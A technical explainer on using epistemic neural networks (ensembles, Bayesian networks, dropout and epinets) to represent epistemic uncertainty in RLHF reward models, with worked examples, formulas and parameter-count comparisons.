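# Epistemic Neural Networks for Representing Uncertainty in Reward Models

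## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what it leaves unknown

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was central to training InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model.

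An ordinary reward model outputs one score per response without indicating how much data supports it. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a kind of network that takes an extra random input, and its outputs vary with that input where the training data don't settle the answer. In a reward model, this variation indicates which scores more human feedback could change.

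### The feedback loop

A language model generates two responses to a prompt, a human rater picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, both responses and the choice as one comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers the second answer. The choice is a single bit, so it doesn't show whether the rater objected to the outdated name or liked the caveat. Developers accept this limited information because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

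Most of the reward model is a pretrained language model. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next token, and keep the rest as a backbone. The backbone turns the prompt and response into an embedding, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B. A small head then maps the embedding to one number, the reward.

The last step adjusts the language model, which in this role researchers call the policy. As Liu and colleagues write it, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

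$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

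Developers can run this loop once or many times. In the offline version, they first collect all the comparisons, using responses from the original language model, then fit the reward model and train the policy. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also built an online version that handles 64 prompts at a time and updates the reward model and the policy after each batch. Unlike the offline version, the online version lets developers use the current reward model to help choose which responses the rater sees next.

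### From choices to scores

Raters never give a score, so the fitting procedure needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

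Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9, and a deficit of the same size gives 0.1.

Fitting then means choosing the network's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $n$ comparisons, with $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the observed choice a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave that choice 0.1. Each training step raises the chosen response's reward relative to the other's, and raises it more when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If a share $q$ of raters prefers $y$, the expected loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing $y$ equals $q$, so with enough choices and a flexible enough network, the prediction should settle at $q$.

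Only the difference in rewards appears in either formula. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. This is harmless in ordinary use because the ranking of responses stays the same, but it can mislead anyone who measures uncertainty by training several reward models and looking at the spread of their scores. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 1 while another scores them 103 and 101. The scores differ by 100, yet both models give the first response a 0.88 probability of being chosen. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. Comparing reward differences across models, or the choice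 probabilities calculated from them, is safer than comparing raw scores.

### Two reasons for a prediction of one half

Suppose a fitted reward model predicts 0.5 for a pair of responses. Perhaps many raters have judged similar pairs and split evenly, in which case 0.5 is correct and will stay correct. Or perhaps the training data contain nothing like this pair, and the two scores are equal only because no comparison has separated them. Osband and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing that people might label a rabbit or a duck. If a classifier outputs 0.5, its user can't tell whether people disagree about the drawing or whether more training would lead the classifier to favor one animal.

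Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain after any amount of data of the same kind. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the disagreement between raters in a pool together with each rater's own inconsistency from one occasion to the next, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of how the pool as a whole judges.

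*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and raters disagree over which is better. More data of the same kind, meaning more anonymous choices, would only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer the short answer. A profile of each rater might well predict who prefers which, but profiles are a different kind of data.

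Such splits are common. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual annotations behind two preference datasets. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators per pair. Both counts exclude pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The researchers then sorted samples of the disagreements by hand and found that over 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and a more careful rater might have changed the label in those cases. But someone who bought more labels for every pair near 0.5 would probably spend a good part of the budget on questions of taste.

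Real reward models also fall short of the ideal of predicting a probability near 0.5 when annotators are split. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on these datasets, the models favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Majority voting explains part of this, because it gives a three-to-one split and a unanimous verdict the same label, but the pattern persisted when the researchers trained on every individual annotation. A reward model's choice probability can therefore misrepresent how divided the raters are, and it also doesn't show how well the data support the prediction. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty addresses only the second problem.

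Policy training does not use this distinction. In the basic update rule of Asghari and colleagues, the strength of the update towards a response is its predicted choice probability minus one half, so a pair at 0.5 does not move the policy towards either response, whatever the reason for the 0.5. The reason matters when deciding what data to gather.

The Bradley–Terry model can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* states the usual assumption that a fixed but unknown reward function sets the odds, and that the rater's choice is a weighted coin flip at those odds. All the aleatoric uncertainty then comes from the flip, and all uncertainty about the reward function is epistemic. Some researchers add random noise to the rewards themselves, which flattens the logistic curve towards 0.5 and makes both the rewards and the flip sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Work on epistemic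 neural networks for reward models has assumed a fixed reward function.

### One rater, then two

A small example shows how to tell the two cases apart. Model A predicts with certainty that half of all raters prefer the first response. Model B gives equal weight to the hypothesis that 90% of raters prefer the first response and the hypothesis that 10% do. Under the first hypothesis, the first response's reward is 2.2 higher than the second's, and under the other it is 2.2 lower.

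For a single rater's label, model B's probability is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, the same as model A's. This is a marginal prediction, a probability for one label alone. No score based on marginal predictions can distinguish the two models.

If two raters judge the same pair without seeing each other's choice, a joint prediction gives a probability to each combination of their labels.

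| Choices of the two raters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first response | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| First rater chooses the first, second rater the second | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| First rater chooses the second, second rater the first | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both choose the second response | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Model B's 0.41 is the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.1^2$, and its 0.09 is $0.9 \times 0.1$ under either hypothesis. The raters do not influence each other in either model. Their choices are correlated under B only because both depend on which hypothesis is true, and that is unknown.

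That correlation makes a label informative. If the first rater chooses the first response, Model B's probability that the second rater will do the same is $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, since the first choice raises the weight on the 90% hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A second choice in the same direction raises the prediction to 0.89. More such choices bring it closer to 0.9 but never above it, because one rater in ten disagrees even under the 90% hypothesis. Model A's prediction stays at 0.5 throughout.

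Model B thus contains both kinds of uncertainty, and a standard identity separates them. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the first response under a given hypothesis, the variance of a single choice is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big],$$

with the epistemic part first and the aleatoric part second. The total is 0.25 for both models. For A all of it is aleatoric. For B the split is 0.16 epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric.

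An ordinary network always behaves like Model A here, because it has only one probability per input. The only joint prediction it allows is the product of those probabilities, which treats the labels as independent. The error from this assumption grows with the number of labels. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. In the first, each toss independently has a 1/3 chance of landing tails. In the second, the coin lands the same way on every toss, with a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on one toss, but for ten tails in a row, the first gives 1 in 59,049 and the second still gives 1 in 3.

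This difference affects which choice is best. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice between a coin known to be fair and a coin that lands either always heads or always tails, each with probability one half. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin first, keep it if it shows heads, and switch to the fair coin if it shows tails. Marginal predictions alone give no reason to start with one coin over the other, because they are the same for both.

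Joint predictions can also cover responses to different prompts. Suppose Model B's two hypotheses were about whether raters like short answers in general. A rater's choice on the necklace question would then shift its predictions for every other pair in which one response is much longer than the other.

### Which comparison to buy

Good human labels are expensive, but standard practice does little to choose which ones to collect. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) use the term passive exploration for sampling two distinct responses from the language model and sending them to a rater without further selection. A label on Model B's pair resolves, on average, a little over half a bit of uncertainty about which hypothesis holds, while a label on Model A's pair gives no information about the rater pool if Model A's certainty is warranted.

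Lail tested the value of this distinction on a related task, in which a language model predicts how human annotators will label pairs of sentences. The dataset holds 100 human labels for each of 3,113 items. With a budget that covered a tenth of the items, choosing items to label by estimated epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more prediction error than choosing them by total uncertainty. A much cruder rule, labelling the items that had the fewest labels so far, did about as well. In that experiment every item was about equally unfamiliar to the model, so the label counts contained nearly all the useful information.

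Counting labels is less useful in the RLHF loop. In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, every prompt is unique and the language model samples new responses each time, so each candidate pair has a label count of zero. Developers also can't simply ask a language model how sure it is. Lail had one predict the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no information and below 1 when they contained a weak hint, though its errors were almost the same size in both cases.

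The remaining task is to infer, from comparisons on other prompts, where the reward model's predictions still depend on which of several plausible reward functions is true. This requires a reward model that can represent several such functions at once, using an amount of compute that is practical with a backbone of billions of parameters. A developer can then use that model to compute which pair of candidate responses to show the next rater.

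## What an epistemic neural network is, and how it relates to ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ordinary neural network is a function $f_\theta(x)$ that gives exactly one output for each input $x$ once training has fixed the parameters $\theta$. Osband and colleagues define an epistemic neural network (ENN) as a function $f_\theta(x,z)$ with a second input $z$, called the epistemic index, and a fixed probability distribution $P_Z$, called the reference distribution, over the values of $z$. The computer draws the index at random from $P_Z$ before running the network, so the index carries no information about the prompt, the responses or the rater.

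Fixing $z$ at one value turns the ENN into an ordinary function of $x$, which researchers call a particle. Training adjusts $\theta$ but not $P_Z$. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), which applies these networks to decision problems, treats variation in the output across values of $z$ as a sign of uncertainty that future data might resolve. The definition of an ENN does not guarantee that this intended interpretation is correct.

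### Rewards and joint predictions

In a reward model, the ordinary input is a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and the ENN's output is a reward $r(x,y \mid z)$. For a fixed $z$, the Bradley–Terry model works as before:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid z) - r(x,y' \mid z)\big).$$

Both responses must be scored with the same $z$. Suppose the two reward models from earlier are two particles, one scoring a pair of responses 3 and 1 and the other scoring them 103 and 101. With a shared $z$, the difference is always 2. With a separate draw for each response, the difference could also be $3 - 101 = -98$ or $103 - 1 = 102$, which would put the predicted probability of choosing the first response near 0 or near 1, even though both particles give the same difference.

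A joint prediction for several comparisons averages over the index. If $c_t$ is the rater's choice in comparison $t$, then

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz)\,\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} P(c_t \mid x_t, y_t, y_t', z).$$

To compute the joint probability of several choices, we draw a $z$, find the probability of each choice under that $z$, and multiply these probabilities together. We then average the products over different draws of $z$. We can multiply the probabilities because fixing $z$ fixes the reward function, so the only remaining randomness is in the raters' choices, which is independent from one choice to the next.

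Model B, the example with two hypotheses about the raters, is an ENN with two equally likely values of $z$, one for each hypothesis. Averaging over them gives 0.41, the probability in the earlier table that two raters both choose the first response. If a programmer instead draws a new $z$ for each rater, each rater's probability averages to 0.5 and the product is 0.25, the same as for Model A. Every single-label prediction would still be correct, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the mistake.

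Allowing only mixtures of independent predictions isn't restrictive for repeated labels on one pair. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that if someone's beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes don't depend on the order of the outcomes, those beliefs must be a mixture of this kind, in which the outcomes are independent draws once an unknown probability is fixed. Anonymous raters who judge the same pair fit the condition, since there is no reason to treat the fifth rater differently from the second.

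### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately and usually from different random starting weights. The networks should give similar outputs where the data determine the answer, but their different starting weights can make them disagree elsewhere.

Writing an ensemble of $K$ networks as an ENN takes one line. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* makes $P_Z$ the uniform distribution on the numbers 1 to $K$ and sets

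$$f_\theta(x,z) = f_{\theta_z}(x).$$

In an ensemble, the parameter vector $\theta$ contains the weights of all $K$ networks, and the index $z$ is the number of the network to run. Dwaracherla and colleagues built their reward model this way, using ten small networks that all take the same backbone's embedding as input, with $z$ drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to 10.

Asghari and colleagues let $z$ run from 0 to 100. Index 0 selects an ordinary reward model, stored in the same network, that gives a single best estimate of the reward. Indices 1 to 100 select the particles. The paper's uncertainty measure is the variance of the choice probability over indices 1 to 100 only, so the reference distribution is uniform on those hundred values.

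An ensemble is therefore one kind of ENN, not an alternative to ENNs. Both of these RLHF studies used ensembles of small heads, so their results don't show that other kinds of ENN would do as well or better with human feedback.

### Distributions over weights

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single weight vector with a probability distribution over weight vectors. In the textbook version, the developer starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each weight vector is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior. For a reward model fitted to comparisons $D$ it is

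$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Weight vectors that gave the observed choices higher probabilities gain plausibility, and the others lose it. A prediction is an average over the posterior.

Nobody can evaluate the formula exactly for a large network, because the constant of proportionality requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Practical methods choose a simpler family of distributions and search within it for a good approximation. Bayes by Backprop, a 2015 method, gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation that training adjusts.

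A Bayesian neural network with an independent normal distribution over each weight can be written as an ENN. To sample from it, a computer draws a standard normal number $z_i$ for each weight and sets the weight to $m_i + s_i z_i$, where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the weight's mean and standard deviation. It then runs the network with those weights. The list of normal draws is the epistemic index, and the means and standard deviations are the trainable parameters.

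Osband and colleagues treat this as a special case of a hypermodel, a function $g$ that turns the index into a complete set of weights for some base network:

$$f(x,z) = f_{g(z)}(x).$$

The index can be shorter than the weight vector. In early experiments, a linear hypermodel produced every weight in the network from an index of 20 numbers. An ensemble can also be written as a linear hypermodel. If $z$ is a list of $K$ digits with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then multiplying it by a matrix whose columns are the ensemble's $K$ weight vectors selects one of them.

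A network with dropout is also an epistemic neural network. Dropout sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed continuing to do this when the network makes predictions and using the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty. Here $z$ is the mask, a string of zeros and ones that determines which units stay on, and the reference distribution is a series of independent weighted coin flips. A layer of 1,024 units has $2^{1024}$ possible masks, so dropout has far more particles than an ensemble. But they all share one set of weights, while each ensemble member has its own.

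Dropout and ensembles also count as Bayesian neural networks in a loose sense. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing all the weights that lead out of it, so a random dropout mask is equivalent to a random weight vector. An ensemble is equivalent to drawing one of $K$ weight vectors, each with probability $1/K$. Neither method uses Bayes' rule to obtain its distribution over weights, so "Bayesian" here means only that the weights are drawn at random.

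### What Theorem 3 proves

The first version of *Epistemic Neural Networks*, from 2021, described ENNs as "mathematically equivalent" to Bayesian neural networks. Theorem 3 in the version that Osband and colleagues published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 seems to contradict this. According to the theorem, every Bayesian neural network over a given base network can be written as an ENN, but some ENNs cannot be written as a Bayesian neural network over the same base network.

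A base network is a fixed architecture, such as a linear reward head, and a Bayesian neural network over it is a family of distributions over its weights. One model expresses another if, for every setting of the second model's parameters, some setting of the first's produces the same distribution over whole functions. This means that the outputs at any collection of inputs have the same joint distribution, not just the same distribution at each input separately, so the two models make the same joint predictions.

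The first half uses a transport map, a function that converts draws from one distribution into draws from another. For example, if a network has one weight that equals 1 with probability 0.3 and 5 otherwise, the map takes a $z$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if $z$ is below 0.3 and 5 if not. With several weights, the map sets each one in turn from its own uniform draw, using that weight's distribution given the weights already set. If $g$ is the map, the required ENN is again $f_{g(z)}(x)$. The result is unsurprising because sampling code already transforms random numbers, and the ENN form just makes those numbers an explicit input.

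For the second half, Osband and colleagues give a counterexample with a linear base network, $f_\theta(x) = \theta^\top x$. Their ENN adds an offset proportional to the index:

$$f(x,z) = \theta^\top x + a z.$$

At the input $x = 0$, every linear function outputs zero whatever its weights, so every distribution over $\theta$ predicts zero with certainty. The ENN outputs $az$ there, which varies whenever $a$ isn't zero and $z$ isn't constant, so no distribution over the linear network's weights can reproduce it.

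The proof is correct, but adding an intercept $b$ to the base network, so that it computes $\theta^\top x + b$, closes the gap it identifies. If $\theta$ has a single value with certainty and $b$ has the distribution of $az$, this Bayesian neural network matches the ENN exactly. Any ENN can be matched this way by treating $z$ as one more unknown weight of a larger network, with $P_Z$ as its distribution. The 2021 version used this argument to show equivalence. The two versions are consistent if the condition is made explicit, because the models are equivalent when the base network may grow to include $z$ but not when it must stay fixed.

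So Theorem 3 doesn't show that there is a form of uncertainty Bayesian methods can't represent. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* claims only that some ENNs cannot be expressed "naturally" as Bayesian neural networks.

In a reward model the counterexample has no effect. The offset $az$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the reward difference and leaves every choice probability unchanged. To change the choice probabilities, the offset must differ between responses. For example, three responses to one prompt might have 100, 200 and 300 words and embeddings equally spaced along a line. A linear head always gives the middle response the average of the other two rewards, so no draw of the weights ranks it strictly first. If raters like medium-length answers best, a distribution over linear heads assigns that possibility zero probability. An exploration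 rule that picks the response with the highest reward under each particle would show the 200-word answer only in a tie.

An ENN can fix this by adding $z$ times a bonus for the middle response. Some particles then rank it first, and comparisons can confirm or refute them. But a developer could also replace the linear head with a small nonlinear network and put a distribution over its weights. Both approaches represent the missing hypothesis, so the choice depends on how much compute each needs and how well it trains. Osband and colleagues introduced the ENN partly for a similar practical reason, to accommodate their epinet, a small add-on network that takes $z$ as an input and doesn't fit the usual Bayesian template.

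### Freedom to design for predictions

A posterior over weights contains much detail that raters' choices cannot reveal. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 1,024 units therefore has $1024!$ arrangements that compute the same function, and an exact posterior gives them equal plausibility if the prior does. Approximating the posterior over weights requires dealing with these copies in some way, which is unnecessary if the goal is only good joint predictions.

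The ENN definition encourages the second attitude. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) calls it a "function-space approach", because the average is over $z$ while the parameters stay fixed. When the output is a number such as a measured property of a molecule, the joint prediction is the distribution of the whole list $f(x_1,z),\dots,f(x_N,z)$ as $z$ varies. A large network can produce a rich joint distribution with a short index and few extra parameters if its design lets $z$ affect the output in useful ways.

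ENNs also don't require Bayes' rule, since a developer can train one by ordinary gradient descent on a loss averaged over values of $z$. They can still be interpreted in Bayesian terms. Drawing $z$ before training yields a random reward function, which Dwaracherla and colleagues treat as a sample from a prior over reward functions. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network yields samples from the matching posterior, and the one positive result that Osband and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) covers only linear models with Gaussian noise.

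### Variation with no guarantee behind it

The definition includes models that are useless for representing uncertainty. An ordinary network is an ENN whose output ignores $z$, so its particles all give the same scores. A network that ignores the data and outputs a random score for each response is also an ENN, but its particles' scores differ as much after training as before.

Dropout can behave a little like the second case. Suppose a toy model has one hidden unit and predicts preferences for a single pair of responses, with 90% of raters preferring the first, and the dropout mask turns the unit off 5% of the time. Training sets the weight so that the predicted probability is 0.9 when the unit is on. When it is off, the reward difference is zero and the prediction is 0.5. More comparisons fix the weight more precisely but don't change the mask, so about one run in twenty still predicts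 0.5. This variation looks like epistemic uncertainty when measured as spread across $z$, but more data doesn't remove it. A larger network can reduce the effect by spreading its prediction over many units, but the mask's randomness still comes from the dropout rate rather than the amount of data.

In 2021, Osband and colleagues compared several kinds of ENN with exact Bayesian inference. They drew true functions from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which Bayes' rule has an exact solution, generated noisy data from them, and measured how far each method's distribution of outputs was from the exact posterior. An ensemble of 30 networks, with two additions to the usual training procedure, did best. Even after tuning, dropout did about ten times worse on average than a standard normal guess that ignored the data. With more data per input dimension, though, it beat that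 guess and overtook Bayes by Backprop. All of these methods satisfy the definition of an ENN, but their quality differed greatly.

In the same experiments, the researchers also trained a pair of networks to output the mean and variance of the 30-member ensemble's predictions at each input. These networks matched the ensemble's average score without running the 30 members at prediction time. However, that score was computed one input at a time, and a mean and variance for each input don't determine how the outputs at different inputs vary together.

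To make joint predictions from a mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, one has to choose how to use the index. The simplest ENN is $\mu(x) + s(x)z$, where $z$ is a single normal random number shared by all inputs. It has the right spread at every input, but it makes the uncertainty perfectly correlated across inputs. In a reward model, a rater's choice about the gold and silver necklaces would then shift the score of every response with any remaining uncertainty, including responses about tax law. If each input had its own independent random number instead, the choice would not change the scores of responses to even another question about gifts.

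## Choosing an architecture for the reward model

The definition of an ENN doesn't specify where the index enters the network, and in a reward model that choice largely determines how much memory and compute are needed. A hundred separate copies of a nine-billion-parameter reward model would have 900 billion parameters, and scoring one response under every particle would take a hundred backbone passes. Researchers have mostly avoided this by running the backbone once and letting $z$ affect only a small part of the network after it.

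### Small heads on a shared backbone

Dwaracherla and colleagues built a simple version in 2024. They froze the backbone of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and trained ten heads on its embeddings. Each head is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers of 128 units and one output for the reward.

If the embedding has $d$ numbers and each hidden layer has $h$ units, a head of this kind has

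$$(d+1)h + (h+1)h + (h+1)$$

parameters, where each "+1" accounts for the constant that every unit adds to its inputs. With the 4,096-number embedding of LLaMA 7B, a head with layers of 128 units would have about 541,000 parameters. Ten heads would have 5.4 million, less than 0.1% of the backbone.

Heads this small may limit what the reward model can learn. In the 2024 experiments, win rates levelled off as comparisons accumulated, no matter how the researchers chose the responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's capacity, by which they loosely mean the number of parameters it can learn from feedback.

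In 2026, Asghari and colleagues used more and larger heads on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. Their design has a point-estimate head for index 0 and 100 particles, each with a trainable head and a prior network whose random weights stay fixed. The prior networks are meant to keep the particles different where comparisons don't constrain them. The parameter counts below assume that every head directly reads an embedding of 3,584 numbers, the width of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

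| Part | Number | Hidden layers | Parameters each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate head | 1 | two of 1,024 units | 4.72 million | 5 million |
| Trainable heads | 100 | two of 1,024 units | 4.72 million | 472 million |
| Fixed prior networks | 100 | two of 256 units | 0.98 million | 98 million |

The sum is 575 million parameters, or 6.4% of nine billion. Asghari and colleagues put the increase at "well under 5%", which is hard to reconcile with these layer widths. The hundred trainable heads alone add just over 5%, and the total drops below 5% only if the embedding has fewer than about 2,600 numbers. Perhaps they shrink the embedding before passing it to the heads, or count the parameters differently, but the addition is small in either case.

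The extra computation is even smaller, because the backbone processes every token and the heads process only one embedding. For a prompt and response of 500 tokens, a nine-billion-parameter backbone needs roughly 4.5 trillion multiplications. Running all 201 heads and prior networks takes about 575 million, roughly 8,000 times fewer. The main drawbacks of the heads are therefore the memory they take up and the work of training a hundred of them.

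Linear heads would be far smaller, at 3,585 parameters each. Asghari and colleagues used a linear head for their algorithms without uncertainty estimates, and found that replacing it with an MLP didn't improve those algorithms. They don't report an ensemble of linear heads. But a distribution over linear heads can give zero probability to a preference that raters might have, as in the earlier example of the 200-word answer.

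Their description leaves one detail of the particles unclear. They call the trainable heads "differential networks", which suggests that the trainable head and its prior network together produce a correction to the point estimate $m_0$:

$$r(x,y \mid z) = m_0(x,y) + d_z(x,y) + p_z(x,y), \qquad z = 1,\dots,100,$$

where $d_z$ is the trainable head and $p_z$ the prior network. But the text also fits a reward of $d_z + p_z$ without $m_0$. The two designs can behave differently. Suppose the corrections change a reward difference by $+1$ in half the particles and by $-1$ in the rest. With no point estimate, the choice probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the point estimate adds a difference of 4, they become 0.99 and 0.95, so the same corrections produce much less variation in the predicted choice.

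More particles give a steadier measure of that variation. If the particles were independent draws from a normal distribution, a variance computed from ten of them would typically be off by about 47%, compared with 14% for a hundred. These errors matter when a developer picks the pair with the highest variance, because some pairs will rank high only because their variance was overestimated. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew 30 indices to compute each variance in the 2024 design, but drawing more doesn't help because there are only ten different heads to draw.

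All these heads take the same embedding as input, so they can't represent uncertainty about the embedding. If the backbone gives two responses nearly identical vectors, every head gives them nearly identical rewards. The particles then all predict 0.5, as Model A did, even if raters have never judged anything like the pair. Training the backbone can eventually separate the two vectors. Asghari and colleagues train theirs through the point-estimate head, while the 2024 backbone stayed frozen.

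### The epinet

An epinet takes the index as an input, so a single small network can do the work of many heads. Osband and colleagues add its output to that of an ordinary base network:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)],\, z\big).$$

In a reward model, $x$ would be a prompt with a response, and $\mu(x)$ would be the single reward that an ordinary reward model assigns to it. The features $\phi(x)$ are activations from the base network, usually from its last hidden layer. The epinet $\sigma$ turns these features and the index into a correction to the reward.

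"sg" stands for stop gradient. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and a stop gradient makes that calculation treat $\phi(x)$ as a constant. The epinet's errors then change only the epinet's own weights, not the features. Osband and colleagues found that this more reliably produced models that performed well on new data. The stop gradient is unnecessary when the base network is already frozen, as in their ImageNet experiments, because its features can't change.

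The epinet has a trainable part and a fixed prior part. The index is a list of $D$ independent standard normal numbers, and the trainable part is a dot product with that list:

$$\sigma^L(\phi,z) = g(\phi,z)^\top z.$$

Here $g$ is an MLP that takes the features and the index $z$ and outputs $D$ numbers. The correction is the dot product of these numbers with $z$. For a classifier, $g$ outputs a separate list of $D$ numbers for each class.

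The dot product lets uncertainty be shared between some responses and not others. This is easiest to see if $g$ ignores its index input, so that each response has a fixed vector $g(\phi)$. The correction then has variance $\|g(\phi)\|^2$, and the difference between two responses' corrections has variance

$$\|g(\phi) - g(\phi')\|^2.$$

Suppose the index has three entries and the two answers to the necklace question have vectors $(3,0,0)$ and $(3,0.5,0)$. Each reward has a standard deviation of about 3, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.5 because the large first entry cancels. If two answers about tax law have vectors that differ only in the third entry, a rater's choice between the necklace answers gives no information about which tax answer is better. The same choice would shift the prediction for two other answers about gifts if their vectors differed in the second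 entry. Neither a single random number shared by all responses nor a separate one for each response can produce this pattern.

Since $g$ also takes $z$ as an input, the correction can depend on the index in more complicated ways than in this example. An ensemble whose heads share their hidden layers is a special case, in which $z$ is a one-hot vector that selects one of $g$'s outputs.

Neither $\mu(x)$ nor $\phi(x)$ depends on $z$, so the model computes both once per response, with one backbone pass, and reruns only the epinet for each sampled index $z$. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Osband and colleagues used an index of 30 numbers and one hidden layer of 50 units. The same trainable network, with a 3,584-number embedding as input and one reward as output, would have about 182,000 parameters. A fixed prior network of the same shape would bring the total to 365,000.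 The heads and prior networks of the 2026 design have nearly 1,600 times as many.

### Epinets against ensembles of whole networks

For the ImageNet comparison, Osband and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 copies. They also froze the weights of single ResNets of four sizes and added an epinet to each. Training an epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for a ResNet.

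The main measure was joint log loss, the negative log of the probability that a joint prediction assigned to the observed labels. The labels came in batches of ten, drawn from two images. The ResNets with epinets did much better on this measure than the ensembles, and one with fewer parameters than two ensemble members combined beat the ensemble of 100. Classification error and the loss on single labels were about the same with an epinet as without one, so an epinet's benefit is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of smaller images.

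The epinet results used 1,000 draws of the index for each prediction, but running the epinet took less than half of the network's total computation. Ten draws were enough to improve on the plain ResNet's joint predictions, and the improvement continued beyond 1,000. An image epinet requires a relatively large amount of computation because its output layer produces 30 numbers for each of the thousand classes. A reward model has only one output, so extra draws would require much less computation.

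Osband and colleagues also compared the epinet with four other methods, each tuned for joint log loss. Dropout improved the joint predictions noticeably, but it needed ten passes through the network and did worse than an ensemble that used similar compute. A method that models how label noise varies between images did nearly as well as the 100-member ensemble but much worse than the epinet. The researchers point out that its formula can be written as a particular kind of epinet, which may help explain why it did so well.

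The Neural Testbed allows a more controlled comparison because its problems are synthetic. Randomly generated networks label random inputs with one of two classes, so the process that generates the data is known. The problems vary in the number of inputs, the number of training examples and the amount of label noise. The epinet had an index of eight numbers, a trainable network with two hidden layers of 15 units, and eight tiny prior networks. It made much better joint predictions than an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks, again with a model less than twice the size of one ensemble member.

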